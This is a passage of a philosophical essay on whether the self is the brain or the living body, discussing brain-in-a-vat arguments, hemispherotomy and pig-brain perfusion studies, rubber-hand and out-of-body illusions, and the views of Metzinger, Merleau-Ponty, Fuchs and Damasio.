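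Hurley and Noë went further and denied that experience supervenes on the brain at all. In one of their examples, goggles change the colour of the light reaching the eye as the eye or the object moves. Once the wearer has adapted, a white object looks white again, but apparently with different brain activity from before. Thompson and Cosmelli object that the two patterns of activity might share a more abstract feature, and that the experience might supervene on that.

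Noë also appeals to a device for blind people, in which a camera worn on the head or on glasses controls a grid of small stimulators on the back or an electrical pad on the tongue. Clark (2009) says in *Spreading the Joy?* that wearers report the feeling of touch eventually gives way to something more like seeing, and that they duck when someone throws a ball at their head. This happens only after they learn how moving the camera changes the signals. Hurley and Noë think this learning explains why the resulting brain activity goes with an experience like seeing rather than touch. Clark replies that the movements may only train the brain, whose activity could then be enough for the experience by itself. The device therefore shows that movement helps shape experience, but it doesn't show that movement is part of it.

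### Is the substitute body only a cause?

Damasio suggested that a brain in a vat receiving imitation signals might have some kind of mind, but probably not a normal one. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who defends a version of the embodied mind, objected that if the imitation is exact, there seems to be no reason the mind wouldn't be normal. If exact imitation is impossible, Shapiro argued, then Damasio is rejecting the thought experiment, not drawing a conclusion from it.

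Thompson and Cosmelli reply on Damasio's behalf that identical inputs do not guarantee identical brain states. Brains are so sensitive to small differences that two receiving the same signals would soon diverge. Most of a brain's inputs also result from its own earlier activity, so after even the smallest divergence, the right input for one brain would be wrong for the other. This explains why the engineers would probably fail. But Block's claim is about identical brain states, however they come about, so facts about identical inputs do not affect it.

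Another reply is that a substitute body would still only be a cause of the experience. An incubator keeps a premature baby alive by doing some of the work of a womb, but it is not part of the baby. Similarly, a substitute body might keep a brain working without being part of what has the experience. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that nobody has a criterion for separating causes from parts in the biology of consciousness. People tend to pick out whichever factor makes the most difference to what they want to explain, and no single factor stands out in a system where everything affects everything else. This answer seems fair, since the criteria for separating causes from parts are unsettled even for kidneys. But it leaves open whether the body is part of the experience, so it does not show that the incubator comparison is wrong.

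Thompson and Cosmelli compare a disembodied brain to a stomach outside the body. The stomach would not digest anything even if it went through all the movements of digestion, and they say that a disembodied brain in the right states would likewise not experience anything. The comparison works only if experience needs something outside the brain in the way that digestion needs food. Dreams suggest that experience does not need an object in front of the eyes, because a dreamer can see a house that is not there. But a dreamer still has a living body, and Thompson and Cosmelli count dreaming as one of the ways that body regulates itself. Dreams therefore count against the idea that all experience requires dealing with the world, but not against the idea that it requires a living body.

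Clark thinks that consciousness probably does depend only on the central nervous system, but rejects the brain in a vat as evidence for this. People with damage to a part of the brain called MT can see the world as a series of still scenes. Clark imagines putting a brain with this damage into a vat that does MT's job, so that the brain experiences motion again. This would not show that MT plays no part in how other people see motion. Likewise, a vat that does the body's job cannot show that the body plays no part in normal experience. A sufficiently advanced vat could even do the work of every neuron except one, and nobody would conclude that experience depends on that neuron alone.

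Clark's argument means that the brain in a vat no longer supports Block and Metzinger's view, but it does not show that the body is part of experience. Noë suggested that rolling a wine across the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce its exact taste. If so, he thought, the wine, the tongue and the rolling would all be part of the experience. Clark answers that it would be the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer that they are part of the experience from how they drive it. He thinks the two sides reach a stalemate here, and that breaking it requires evidence about how the brain produces experience.

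### Two arguments from neuroscience

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that existing evidence favours the view that the brain alone produces experience. Nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks the content of experience moment by moment. Damage to the brain area that represents a body part can take away the experience of that part. People who have lost an arm may still feel pain in it.

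Thompson and Cosmelli reply that Prinz's evidence concerns why a person has one experience rather than another. In a typical experiment, volunteers look at pictures that can appear as either a face or a house, and researchers identify the brain activity that goes with each. But the volunteers are awake throughout, so the results do not explain why they are conscious at all. Being conscious depends on deep structures such as the brainstem and thalamus, some of which also help regulate the heart, the hormones and the rest of the body's internal state.

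This is a good answer to the claim about cells, but the brainstem is inside the skull too. Its close connections with the body show that the two work together, which Prinz can accept. His point about phantom pain is also limited. It shows that someone can feel an arm that is missing, but everyone who has reported such pain had the rest of a living body.

Clark's own argument is about speed. According to some theories, a conscious experience requires groups of neurons in different parts of the brain to fire within a few thousandths of a second of each other. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond much more slowly. Clark compares the body to a wall that lets through the slow vibrations of a hi-fi's bass but blocks much of the treble. An arm cannot carry fast patterns out and back again, so it can influence the process that produces experience but cannot be part of it. Clark still allows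 that gesturing might be part of working out a problem, because reasoning can combine fast and slow steps.

Thompson and Cosmelli object that the body does not always slow things down, since light passes through the eye in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity. That is true, but Clark is mainly concerned with loops that involve movement, and moving the eye is slow. Thompson and Cosmelli also say he assumes that experience is an event inside the head, while they think perceiving is a relationship with the world. Their best objection is that he does not explain why a creature is conscious at all. What someone sees may change in an instant, but being awake is a much slower background condition, and hormones could be part of it even if they act too slowly to help form a single image. Clark could reply that such a condition may only cause consciousness without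 being part of it. His argument also depends on theories of synchronised firing that may be false, and he says only that consciousness is "probably" all in the head.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, leaves part of a living person's brain in a state that resembles the vat. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased part of the cortex and the rest of the brain. The tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply, but it can no longer send commands to the body or receive signals from the senses, except for smell in some patients. The patient is conscious afterwards and can talk, using the other side of the brain. The isolated side cannot report anything, so nobody knows whether it has experiences of its own.

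Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined recordings from scalp electrodes on ten awake children before such operations and about 7 to 35 months afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the side and back of the brain in the other three. In every child, the isolated cortex produced stronger slow waves (fewer than two cycles per second) after surgery than before.

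The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's strength falls from slow waves to fast ones, because the fall is steeper in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. They compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who had taken a nap. The connected side of the patients' brains looked awake, while the isolated side looked like a brain in deep sleep. However, the isolated side's slow waves were smaller and longer than those of natural sleep, and it lacked the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces in sleep.

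The connected side had also lost its links with the isolated cortex, but its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that the slow waves result mainly from losing input from structures below the cortex. This suggests that the cortex cannot stay in a waking state without input from deeper parts of the brain, which fits what Thompson and Cosmelli say about being conscious at all. Block can accept this too, because those deeper parts belong to the brain. The study provides little evidence about whether a brain needs the rest of the body, since a living body still supplied the isolated cortex with blood.

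Colombo and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence of absent or reduced awareness, but they are cautious. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of waking activity. The isolated tissue was also diseased, and its activity was somewhat slower than the other side's even before surgery.

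Evidence from brain scans is less clear. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two boys about three years after surgery. One attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. In both boys, activity in regions of the isolated hemisphere still varied together in organised networks, despite reduced blood flow. The researchers also used a program trained on scans of 26 minimally conscious patients and 19 unresponsive ones, and it rated the isolated hemispheres as less likely to be minimally conscious than the healthy ones. The program had only those two categories, so it could not rate even the healthy hemispheres as fully conscious. Colombo and colleagues describe a later study of a larger group, which also found organised networks and raised the possibility of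 an "island of awareness", cut off from the world but perhaps dreaming. They point out that such networks can also persist in deep sleep and coma.

### Pig brains on artificial support

Experiments on pigs come closer to the vat's life-support system. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) connected the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours to BrainEx, a system that pumped a blood substitute through the arteries in pulses for six hours. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares BrainEx to a blood oxygenator combined with a dialysis machine. These resemble the artificial lungs and kidneys that Thompson and Cosmelli said a vat would need.

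The system restored circulation and some cell functions, and a few neurons in tissue samples could still pass signals. But the brain as a whole showed no organised electrical activity. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the researchers were ready to use anaesthetics and cooling to stop any such activity if it appeared. The experiment shows that brain cells can work after the animal has died, but it gives no reason to think that anything was conscious.

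Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) had more success with living animals in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*. They anaesthetised two pigs and separated the head's blood supply from the rest of the circulation, leaving the brain in the head. A pump then supplied the head with blood for five hours, copying the rhythm and pressure of each pig's heartbeat. Electrodes on the surface of the brain and deep inside it recorded almost the same activity as before.

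This result counts against the claim that the brain has to control its own blood supply. The pump followed a recording of the pig's earlier heartbeat, not the brain's changing needs, and the researchers adjusted the oxygen supply only about once an hour. Thompson and Cosmelli could answer that the pig's own blood vessels were still directing blood to whichever neurons needed it, and that five hours is a short time. They could add that the blood came from pigs, so other organs had already helped to maintain it. The experiment cannot show whether the brain could have had normal experiences, because both pigs were under general anaesthetic until they died.

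Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, tested the effect of connecting a liver to a brain kept alive outside the body. They maintained ten pig brains for six hours, five with only a blood supply and five with a working liver connected to the same circuit. They detected alpha or beta waves, faster rhythms that they associate with conscious activity, in both groups. These waves disappeared after three to five hours in four of the five brains without a liver, but lasted until the end in all five brains with one. The waves also returned, and lasted, in five other brains that had gone about 50 minutes without blood before the researchers connected them to a circuit with a liver.

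The liver may have preserved the waves simply by keeping neurons healthy, so this result may give less support than it first seems to the idea that a working vat has to become more and more like a body. The brains without a liver also swelled and had fewer surviving neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region needed for memory. Part of the liver's contribution may have been to supply ketone bodies, a fuel that the brain can use in place of sugar. A defender of the brain view would count such support as a cause of experience rather than a part of it. Guo and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and warn that tests on a brain outside the body are a limited guide to how well the brain works. Alpha and beta waves are a sign of consciousness in animals whose behaviour can confirm it, but an isolated pig brain has no behaviour.

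## What experiments show about the sense of having a body

Since the late 1990s, psychologists and neuroscientists have made healthy volunteers feel that a rubber hand was theirs, or that they were sitting two metres behind their own backs. These experiments change a person's sense of self. Some philosophers also use them to argue about what the self is, and Metzinger, who took part in one of the experiments, concludes that the self does not exist.

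### A model that people cannot recognise as a model

An animal jumping over a stream has to control its whole body at once, so its brain needs up-to-date information about where the body is and how it is moving. On Metzinger's theory, the brain keeps this information in a model of the whole organism. Blanke and Metzinger call the conscious part of this model "transparent" because people cannot tell by introspection that it is a model, just as someone looking through a clean window does not see the glass. A woman sitting in a chair just feels that she is there, without feeling that her brain is representing her. On Metzinger's theory, this is why people come to believe in a self.

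Blanke and Metzinger argue that three features are together enough for the simplest sense of being someone: identifying with a body as a whole, feeling located in a particular place, and perceiving the world from a point inside that body. They think control over the body normally helps to bring about this sense of self, for instance in childhood, but is not required, so something with no body to move could in principle have it. This fits Metzinger's claim that a brain in a vat could have exactly the same experience as his reader.

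### The rubber hand

In 1998, the psychologists Botvinick and Cohen reported what is now the best-known experiment on body ownership, the feeling that a body or limb is one's own. Ten people each sat with their left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber left hand in view on the table. While each person looked at the rubber hand, the experimenters brushed it and the hidden hand at the same time with two paintbrushes. After ten minutes, people reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed the touch. When they described the experience in their own words, eight of the ten spoke of the rubber hand as theirs.

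A second experiment tested whether people also misjudged where their real hand was. With their eyes closed, they slid the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the brushing, their judgements had shifted an average of 23 millimetres towards the rubber hand. Another group felt and saw the strokes slightly out of time, and their judgements shifted 13 millimetres the other way. The first group reported the illusion for 42 per cent of the time and the second for 7 per cent. Researchers call the shift in felt position "proprioceptive drift", and many later studies use it alongside questionnaires.

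*Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022) gives the usual explanation of the illusion. When someone sees a hand where their own could be, and sees it touched just as they feel a touch, the hand is almost always theirs. The brain therefore combines the sight and the feeling as signals from one hand, even though the person knows that the hand is rubber. Most people feel the illusion within about 15 seconds, but most do not if the seen and felt touches are more than about 300 milliseconds apart.

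The match doesn't have to be close in other respects. In *The curious transference of sensations in the 'mismatched-palm' rubber hand illusion*, Christos, Mulholland and colleagues (2025) touched the palm of a left rubber hand while touching the back of a participant's hidden right hand. Participants still felt the touch on the rubber hand and felt that the hand was theirs.

These experiments concern the sense of self. Feeling that something is part of oneself does not make it so, since the participant does not actually gain a third hand. Brain damage can produce the opposite mistake. Blanke and Metzinger describe patients with right-sided brain damage who insist that their left hand belongs to someone else, often a doctor, nurse or friend. They also point out that both mistakes concern only part of the body. The person still feels like one individual in one place, so an experiment on the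 simplest sense of self has to involve the whole body.

### Two metres behind oneself

In *Video ergo sum* (2007), Lenggenhager, Metzinger, Blanke and another colleague filmed people from behind and showed them the film through goggles, so that they saw their own backs in front of them. While an experimenter stroked their backs, they saw the strokes land on the body ahead. They felt as if that body was theirs, and judged themselves to be closer to it than they were.

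People who saw a mannequin in place of themselves also drifted towards it, according to Scientific American. People who saw a metal block moved slightly towards it, but this shift fell just short of statistical significance. The illusion disappeared if the strokes followed a different rhythm from those in the film, or if the person moved a hand.

In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Ehrsson, 2007), eighteen volunteers sat wearing goggles that showed the view from two cameras two metres behind them. The experimenter touched each person's chest with a plastic rod, out of their sight, while moving a second rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. After two minutes, the volunteers agreed with statements describing the illusion of sitting behind their own bodies and rejected seven control statements. One said, "I was sitting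 over there, behind myself."

Ehrsson then swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras and measured sweating, a sign of fear, in 12 other volunteers by recording how well their skin conducted electricity. Their response was stronger when the two rods had moved together than when they had alternated, and they rated their anxiety higher, at 4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6. To test whether the volunteers had just learned to expect a touch whenever they saw something move, Ehrsson touched 11 more people on the shoulder of the body they could see, so that sight and touch again matched. Their response to the hammer was weaker than after the illusion, so matching touches alone did not explain the fear.

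### Where people feel they are

The two experiments had almost opposite effects. Lenggenhager's volunteers felt drawn towards the body they saw, while Ehrsson's felt they were at the cameras. In National Geographic's *Virtual reality illusions produce out-of-body experiences in the lab*, Ehrsson said the body in front seemed almost like a dummy. Because the experiments had used different postures and questions, Lenggenhager (2009), in *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness*, tried both procedures on people lying down and measured where they felt they were in the same way for each. People felt they were wherever they saw the touch. When this made them feel higher up than they really were, they also felt as if they were floating.

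This explains both of the earlier results, since one group saw the touch on the body ahead and the other saw it next to the cameras. It also means that people do not always feel located at the point from which they see. Heydrich (2013) showed volunteers two virtual bodies, both stroked in time with their own. The volunteers identified with both bodies and reported a stronger feeling of having more than one body than in the control conditions. Their felt position shifted towards the two bodies in only one of the study's two experiments.

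Neither of the 2007 experiments reproduced a full out-of-body experience, as Lenggenhager told National Geographic. Some neurological patients do have them. Blanke and Metzinger distinguish three conditions in which people see a second body of their own:

| Condition | Where the person feels they are | Where the brain damage tends to be |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscopic hallucination | In their own body, looking at a double that they know is not real | Towards the back of the right side |
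| Out-of-body experience | Outside their body, usually above it | Where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet |
| Heautoscopy | In their body, in the double, or in both at once | Where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet |

The locations come from groups of only 7 to 12 patients, and single cases of each condition have followed damage to the other side of the brain.

A volunteer who feels that he is two metres behind his back also feels that he is two metres from his brain. If the illusion counted against the view that he is a body, it would count equally against the view that he is a brain. Dennett's narrator also seemed to be somewhere other than where his brain was, when he seemed to be looking at it through the glass. In both cases it is simpler to say that someone can be wrong about where they are than to conclude that the self can leave the body, or that it was never the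 body.

### Does it follow that there is no self?

Metzinger draws a different conclusion from the illusions. Newen (2018), in *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind*, reconstructs his argument in roughly these steps:

1. The experience of being a self is a construct of the brain.
2. Constructs of the brain are fictional contents.
3. So there is no self, only a brain and the fictional content of its self-model.

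The illusions support step 1. If a few minutes of brushing can change which hand feels like a person's own, the brain presumably also builds the ordinary feeling of ownership from sight, touch and other signals.

Newen objects to step 2 because the same argument would show that there are no tables. The experience of seeing a table is also a construct of the brain, and people sometimes see things that are not there. Metzinger accepts that there are tables, so he cannot also accept step 2. Newen adds that when someone's brain constructs the experience of a table, there is nearly always a table there, because evolution has favoured eyes and brains that get this right. On this view, the rubber hand illusion is a mistake about a real body, just as a trick of the light may be a mistake about a real table.

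This objection defeats the argument as Newen states it, but Metzinger has other arguments. He thinks a self would have to be more than a body or an organism, and that the special feeling of being oneself does not require anything special in the world. One could still call a bundle of features a self, but he thinks it is simpler to leave the self out. He accepts that there are organisms with brains, so much of the disagreement is about whether an organism of the right kind should be called a self.

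Newen argues that "I" in the sentence "I am hungry" refers to the living organism that has a self-model, not to the model itself. When someone says the sentence truthfully, something is hungry, and the content of a model cannot be hungry, just as a map does not get wet by showing a lake. Metzinger could answer that "I" refers to nothing, but then nobody has ever truthfully said that they were hungry, which is hard to believe.

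Newen's example counts against the view that the self is the self-model, but not against the view that it is the brain. Parfit could treat hunger as he treated weight, and say that people are hungry only in the loose sense that their bodies are hungry.

Newen also appeals to lasting traits. A man may be stingy or outgoing for decades, including when he is asleep and has no conscious model of himself, so these traits must belong to something other than his current experience. Again, a defender of the brain view could say they belong to his brain. But Newen thinks some abilities need more than a brain. Knowing how far one can reach, for example, may depend on having actual limbs.

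Newen also argues that the brain uses a lot of energy to represent the organism, which would be hard to explain if the representation were useless. But a useful belief can be false, as when someone catches more trains because they set their watch five minutes fast. Newen claims only that the ordinary view of oneself as an embodied being is roughly right, as Newton's mechanics is in everyday conditions.

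Finally, Newen points out that the illusions all start from real bodily feelings. Lenggenhager's volunteers felt strokes on their actual backs. In another version, making a rubber hand flush in time with a person's heartbeat is enough to make it feel like their own, while merely imagining that it is theirs does not work. Newen concludes that even a badly mistaken sense of self remains anchored in a living body. This is true of everyone tested, but they all had living bodies, so the experiments could not show whether a sense of self requires one.

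### Could the illusion be suggestion?

The argument so far assumes that the illusions result from the way the brain combines the senses. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, proposed that they may result at least partly from suggestion. Some people can readily produce vivid experiences to fit what a situation seems to call for without feeling that they are doing so on purpose, as happens under hypnosis. A participant who watches an experimenter brush a rubber hand can probably guess what they are supposed to feel.

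Lush and colleagues measured how easily 353 students responded to hypnotic suggestions and then gave them the rubber hand test. For each extra point on the five-point suggestibility scale, students rated the illusion about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Suggestibility accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in these ratings, but only 2 per cent of the variation in proprioceptive drift. The researchers also tried to test the effect of expectations directly by telling some students to expect a stronger illusion when the strokes were out of time. This did not change the students' expectations as planned, so the study could not show that expectations cause the illusion.

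Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the same data. Suggestible students gave higher ratings whether or not the strokes matched. But suggestibility had no significant relationship with the difference between the two conditions, which most researchers take to be the illusion. Even the least suggestible quarter of the students reported the illusion when the strokes matched. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, had found a similar pattern in 21 highly hypnotisable people and 19 who were hard to hypnotise. The highly hypnotisable group reported more ownership overall, but matching strokes made about the same difference in both groups.

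Lush and Seth (2022) replied that this comparison cannot settle the question, because people expect a stronger illusion when the strokes match. Highly suggestible people might then have the experience they expect, while others might give the answer they think is wanted. Lush and Seth also analysed responses to the statement that the rubber hand felt like the person's own separately. Average agreement was only 0.7 on a scale from −3 to 3, and their analysis predicted clear agreement only among the most suggestible 31 per cent.

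Slater and Ehrsson then compared the possible influences in a single statistical model. Whether the strokes matched was two to three times as important as suggestibility, and students' stated expectations made very little difference. This is good evidence that the timing of the strokes matters, though it comes from the same 353 students, and stated expectations may not include everything that people pick up from an experiment. The answers also can't be checked independently. Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025) point out in *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement* that a researcher can use a tape to measure a line that looks too long, but has no such measure of how much a hand feels like one's own.

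Metzinger's first step does not depend on who is right, because if suggestion produces the feeling of ownership, that feeling is at least as easy to alter as he supposes. But that explanation would cast doubt on the more specific claim that people ordinarily feel that their bodies are their own because the brain matches sight with touch.

### Brain rhythms and the timing of touch

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, including Ehrsson, have since tested the timing more precisely. In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues, 2026), robots tapped a rubber hand and the person's hidden hand up to half a second apart. After each set of six taps, the person said whether the rubber hand felt like theirs. The researchers used the answers to work out each person's "binding window", a measure of how long the delay could be before the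 illusion failed. In a group of 30, people who tolerated longer delays also tended to judge a flash and a vibration as simultaneous when there was more time between them.

The researchers then recorded alpha waves (rhythms of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second) over the parietal cortex of 46 people. This region, towards the top and back of the brain, helps combine sight and touch. People with slower alpha waves had wider binding windows. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that each cycle works somewhat like a frame of film. A frame lasts about 110 milliseconds at 9 cycles per second and about 90 at 11, so a faster rhythm would make small delays easier to detect.

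To find out whether the rhythm was a cause, they passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of another 30 people. Each person had three sessions on different days, with a slow current, a fast one or a sham treatment:

| Stimulation | Binding window for ownership | Binding window for simultaneity |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (8 cycles per second) | 208 milliseconds | 156 milliseconds |
| Sham | 165 milliseconds | 125 milliseconds |
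| Fast (13 cycles per second) | 138 milliseconds | 101 milliseconds |

Suggestion does not easily explain these results, because people would have had to work out which current they were receiving and how it should affect their tolerance for delays of a fraction of a second. Lush and Seth had warned that expectations may affect even finely timed tests, but they wrote before this experiment.

The study shows that changing brain activity changes when a hand feels like one's own. A defender of the bodily view can accept this, since on that view the brain is the organ that combines the signals. The experiment changed how people judged a rubber hand, but it does not show whether the brain or the whole human being did the judging.

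### Looking for the self in the brain

Slater and Ehrsson report that brain scans show more activity in the premotor and posterior parietal cortex during the rubber hand illusion, and that the increase is larger in people who experience a stronger illusion. Some cells in the same areas of monkeys' brains change their responses during versions of the illusion. Brain activity may also follow the state of the hand itself. *Oscillatory dynamics within fronto-insular-parietal networks integrate thermosensory signals into body ownership* reports an experiment in which mirrors altered people's feeling of owning a hand, and slow rhythms on the right side of the brain tracked changes in the hand's temperature.

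Other researchers have looked for brain activity linked to thinking about oneself. Northoff describes one starting point for this work, which is that people remember information better when it concerns them. For example, someone living in Ottawa remembers a storm that destroyed houses there better than someone in Germany who heard about it on the news. Newen connects the brain's representation of the self with regions along the midline of the cortex, which overlap heavily with those that stay active while a person rests.

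We can't conclude that these regions are the self. Newen cites a study in which the same circuits were active when people thought about their own minds and about other people's. Even a region that responded only to thoughts about oneself might just be where the brain represents the self.

Patients with brain damage show which abilities can survive without others. After surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain, a man known as H.M. forgot each new event within minutes. He could still think about himself in the present and learn new skills. His case suggests that someone can keep a sense of self without being able to add to their life story, which supports the distinction between the minimal and the narrative self.

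Newen also retells the case of a 78-year-old man with severe dementia who usually could not recognise his relatives and could hardly walk unaided. He had played football for a club when he was young. When his visiting grandsons began a game, he got up, joined in, and spent half an hour showing them tricks and explaining how to do them. Newen takes this as a reason to think of the man as an embodied self, whose skills were still available in the right situation. The case shows that much of what is distinctive about a person can outlast their ability to tell their own story. But footballing skill depends on the brain as well as the legs, so a defender of the brain view could say that it had survived in the parts of his brain that the disease had not yet destroyed.

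## The living body as the self

Newen's footballer did not seem to work out where each foot should go and then send it there. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) thought that most human movement is like this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*, he complained that philosophers tend to treat the body as an object that a mind directs. The brain view usually keeps this picture, but with the brain directing the body instead of the mind.

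### The body one lives through and the body one looks at

Descartes thought that self and body were two things so closely joined that they formed a unit. He denied that he was in his body as a pilot is in a ship. Merleau-Ponty thought that self and body were one thing. "I am in my body, or rather I am my body," he wrote, in a passage that Thompson quotes in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*. He meant a body that perceives, acts and has a point of view on the things around it, not just a complicated physical object.

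A woman can look at her hand and notice a scratch on it. When she picks up a cup of hot tea, she feels the heat in her fingers, but her attention is on the cup. Philosophers in Merleau-Ponty's tradition call the body as she experiences it in this second way the "lived body", and distinguish it from the body as an object that she or anyone else can look at. If she presses her right hand against her left, she can switch between the two experiences. At first her right hand explores the left as a thing with skin and bones, and then the left hand begins to feel the right. Merleau-Ponty thought this was one way a person's own body differs from everything else they perceive, since a table never starts to feel the hand that touches it.

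His argument that people do not operate their bodies as they operate objects runs roughly as follows:

1. To examine or use an object, a person needs a body, for instance to walk round the object or pick it up.
2. If her own body were just one more object of this kind, she would need a second body to examine and use it.
3. She would then have to live through that second body without operating it, or else need a third.
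4. So there must be some body that she does not operate as an object, and the only candidate is the one she has.

Merleau-Ponty's argument works well against Descartes's successors, who separated the self from the body, but less well against the brain view. A brain does not need hands to send signals down the spinal cord, because sending signals is what its neurons do. Metzinger can also explain why a body does not feel like a tool, since on his theory people cannot recognise the brain's model of the body as a model. An experienced driver stops noticing the steering wheel without becoming part of the car. Merleau-Ponty may have correctly described what it is like to have a body but not shown what the self is.

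Thompson points out that someone reaching for a teacup identifies it by where it is in relation to their hands, not by its position in the room, and takes hold of it in a way that suits drinking. What they see also depends on how they have just moved. Perceiving and acting are therefore parts of one continuous process, and it is artificial to divide it into stages in which the brain receives data about the cup, calculates its position and then issues commands. A defender of the brain view can give up that division and still hold that the self is the organ that coordinates the process.

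### Moving without watching

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher distinguishes two things that people often call "body image". *An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* gives his definition of the body schema as a system of skills for moving and sensing that "function without awareness or the need for perceptual monitoring", and of the body image as a system of perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about one's own body. For example, a man's belief that his legs are too short is part of his body image, while the skills that keep him upright are part of his body schema.

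The body schema explains how someone can reach for a cup just by wanting it and seeing where it is, without watching their arm. As the arm moves, nerve endings in the muscles, joints and skin send back signals about its position. The brain also uses its own commands to predict those signals, so it can correct the movement if the arm lags behind. Meanwhile, the muscles of the trunk and legs adjust to the shift in weight.

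Two patients suggest that the body schema and body image can be damaged independently. According to *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*, R.S., who had parietal lobe damage, had trouble detecting touches but could locate them more often than expected by chance. G.L. had lost the large nerve fibres that carry information about touch and position. She could say where she felt something on her skin or show the place on a picture of a body, but when blindfolded she had difficulty pointing to the spot where a cold object had touched her. The usual interpretation is that R.S. had a damaged body image and G.L. a damaged body schema.

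Thompson thinks the distinction between schema and image leaves out the awareness a woman has of her own hand while she is busy with the cup. The schema works unconsciously, and the image is of the body as an object, so this awareness is neither. He follows the philosopher Dorothée Legrand, who holds that it depends on a match between what someone intends to do, the movement they make, and what they then feel and see.

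None of this shows whether the self is a brain or a body. In *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023), Gallagher distinguishes "strong" theories of embodiment, in which the body outside the brain helps to explain thinking, from "weak" ones, which rely almost entirely on the brain's representations of the body. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends a weak theory, which Gallagher calls strikingly disembodied because a brain in a well-equipped vat could have the same kind of representations. If the body schema is a set of representations like these, a defender of the brain view can accept everything Gallagher says about reaching for cups.

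### The brain as an organ of a living being

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs has developed one of the fullest recent versions of the bodily view. *You Are (Not) Your Brain* (Craffert, 2024) sets out his position alongside that of the neuroscientists he opposes. Fuchs calls the brain an "organ of mediation and resonance, not the creator of our world". He means that the brain connects a living being with its surroundings, for example by linking thirst to the sight of a cup and a movement of the arm, rather than producing a world inside the head for itself to look at. In Fuchs's view, the whole living being, rather than the brain, is thirsty, sees the cup and drinks, and this living being is the person.

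Fuchs holds that the lived body and the physical body are two aspects of one living thing. When a frightened patient feels his heart pounding and a doctor takes his pulse, both are dealing with the same heart, but only the patient experiences it from within. Nagel similarly suggested that the brain has mental properties as well as the physical ones a surgeon can observe. So the idea of two aspects does not by itself favour the body over the brain. Fuchs could add that the patient feels his heart and not his neurons, but a man with a phantom arm likewise feels an arm he does not have, and not his neurons.

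Craffert draws on Aristotle to support Bennett and Hacker's claim that only a whole human being can think. Wholes often have properties that their parts lack. For example, an apple's surface is red, though none of its atoms is. But a whole can also share a property with one of its parts. Both an animal and its stomach digest food, so the apple example does not show whether thinking belongs only to the whole human being or also to a part, such as the brain.

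Craffert also maintains that nobody can both be a brain and have one. But Fuchs holds that a person both is a body and has one. If having a body is compatible with being one, then having a brain cannot rule out being one. Fuchs's argument that the brain cannot do its work alone is stronger, though a defender of the brain view will say that this makes the rest of the body a cause of the self, not a part of it.

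### Damasio on feeling

Damasio gives a biological reason for thinking that the body does more for the self than keep neurons alive. An animal dies unless its temperature, water, blood sugar and much else stay within narrow limits. In Damasio's terms, emotions are changes in the body that help it survive, such as the faster heartbeat and tense muscles of fear. Feelings are what the animal experiences as its brain maps these changes. On this account, thirst is how the animal experiences a shortage of water that could kill it, rather than a neutral piece of information about water.

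Damasio holds that the simplest sense of self comes from the brain's continuous mapping of the body, and that the self of memory and biography builds on it. *Out of my real body* summarises his view that an autobiographical self appears when records of past experience and maps of the whole body come together in certain regions of the brain. Thompson makes the related claim that self-regulation is essential to having feelings at all, and that it shows in whether someone is alert or tired, hungry or full.

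Damasio explains why input should matter to the one who receives it, which the input-output account leaves unexplained. But his maps are in the brain, and he allows that the brain can sometimes imitate the effects of a bodily change that has not happened. Someone who remembers an embarrassing dinner may feel a little of the embarrassment without blushing. If the brain could imitate all such effects, the body would be only the usual cause of feeling, not part of it. A defender of the brain view could also say that the self is the regulator and the body is what it regulates. This is harder to maintain, because the brain's own temperature and sugar supply also have to be regulated, and the liver and kidneys do some of the regulating.

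### Ian Waterman

In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, a stomach illness set off an immune reaction that destroyed his sense of where his limbs were. He also lost his sense of touch from the neck down, but he could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles worked normally. Proske and Gandevia report in *Proprioception* that he was not paralysed but could not control how his limbs moved, and that he felt disembodied, as if he were floating in air.

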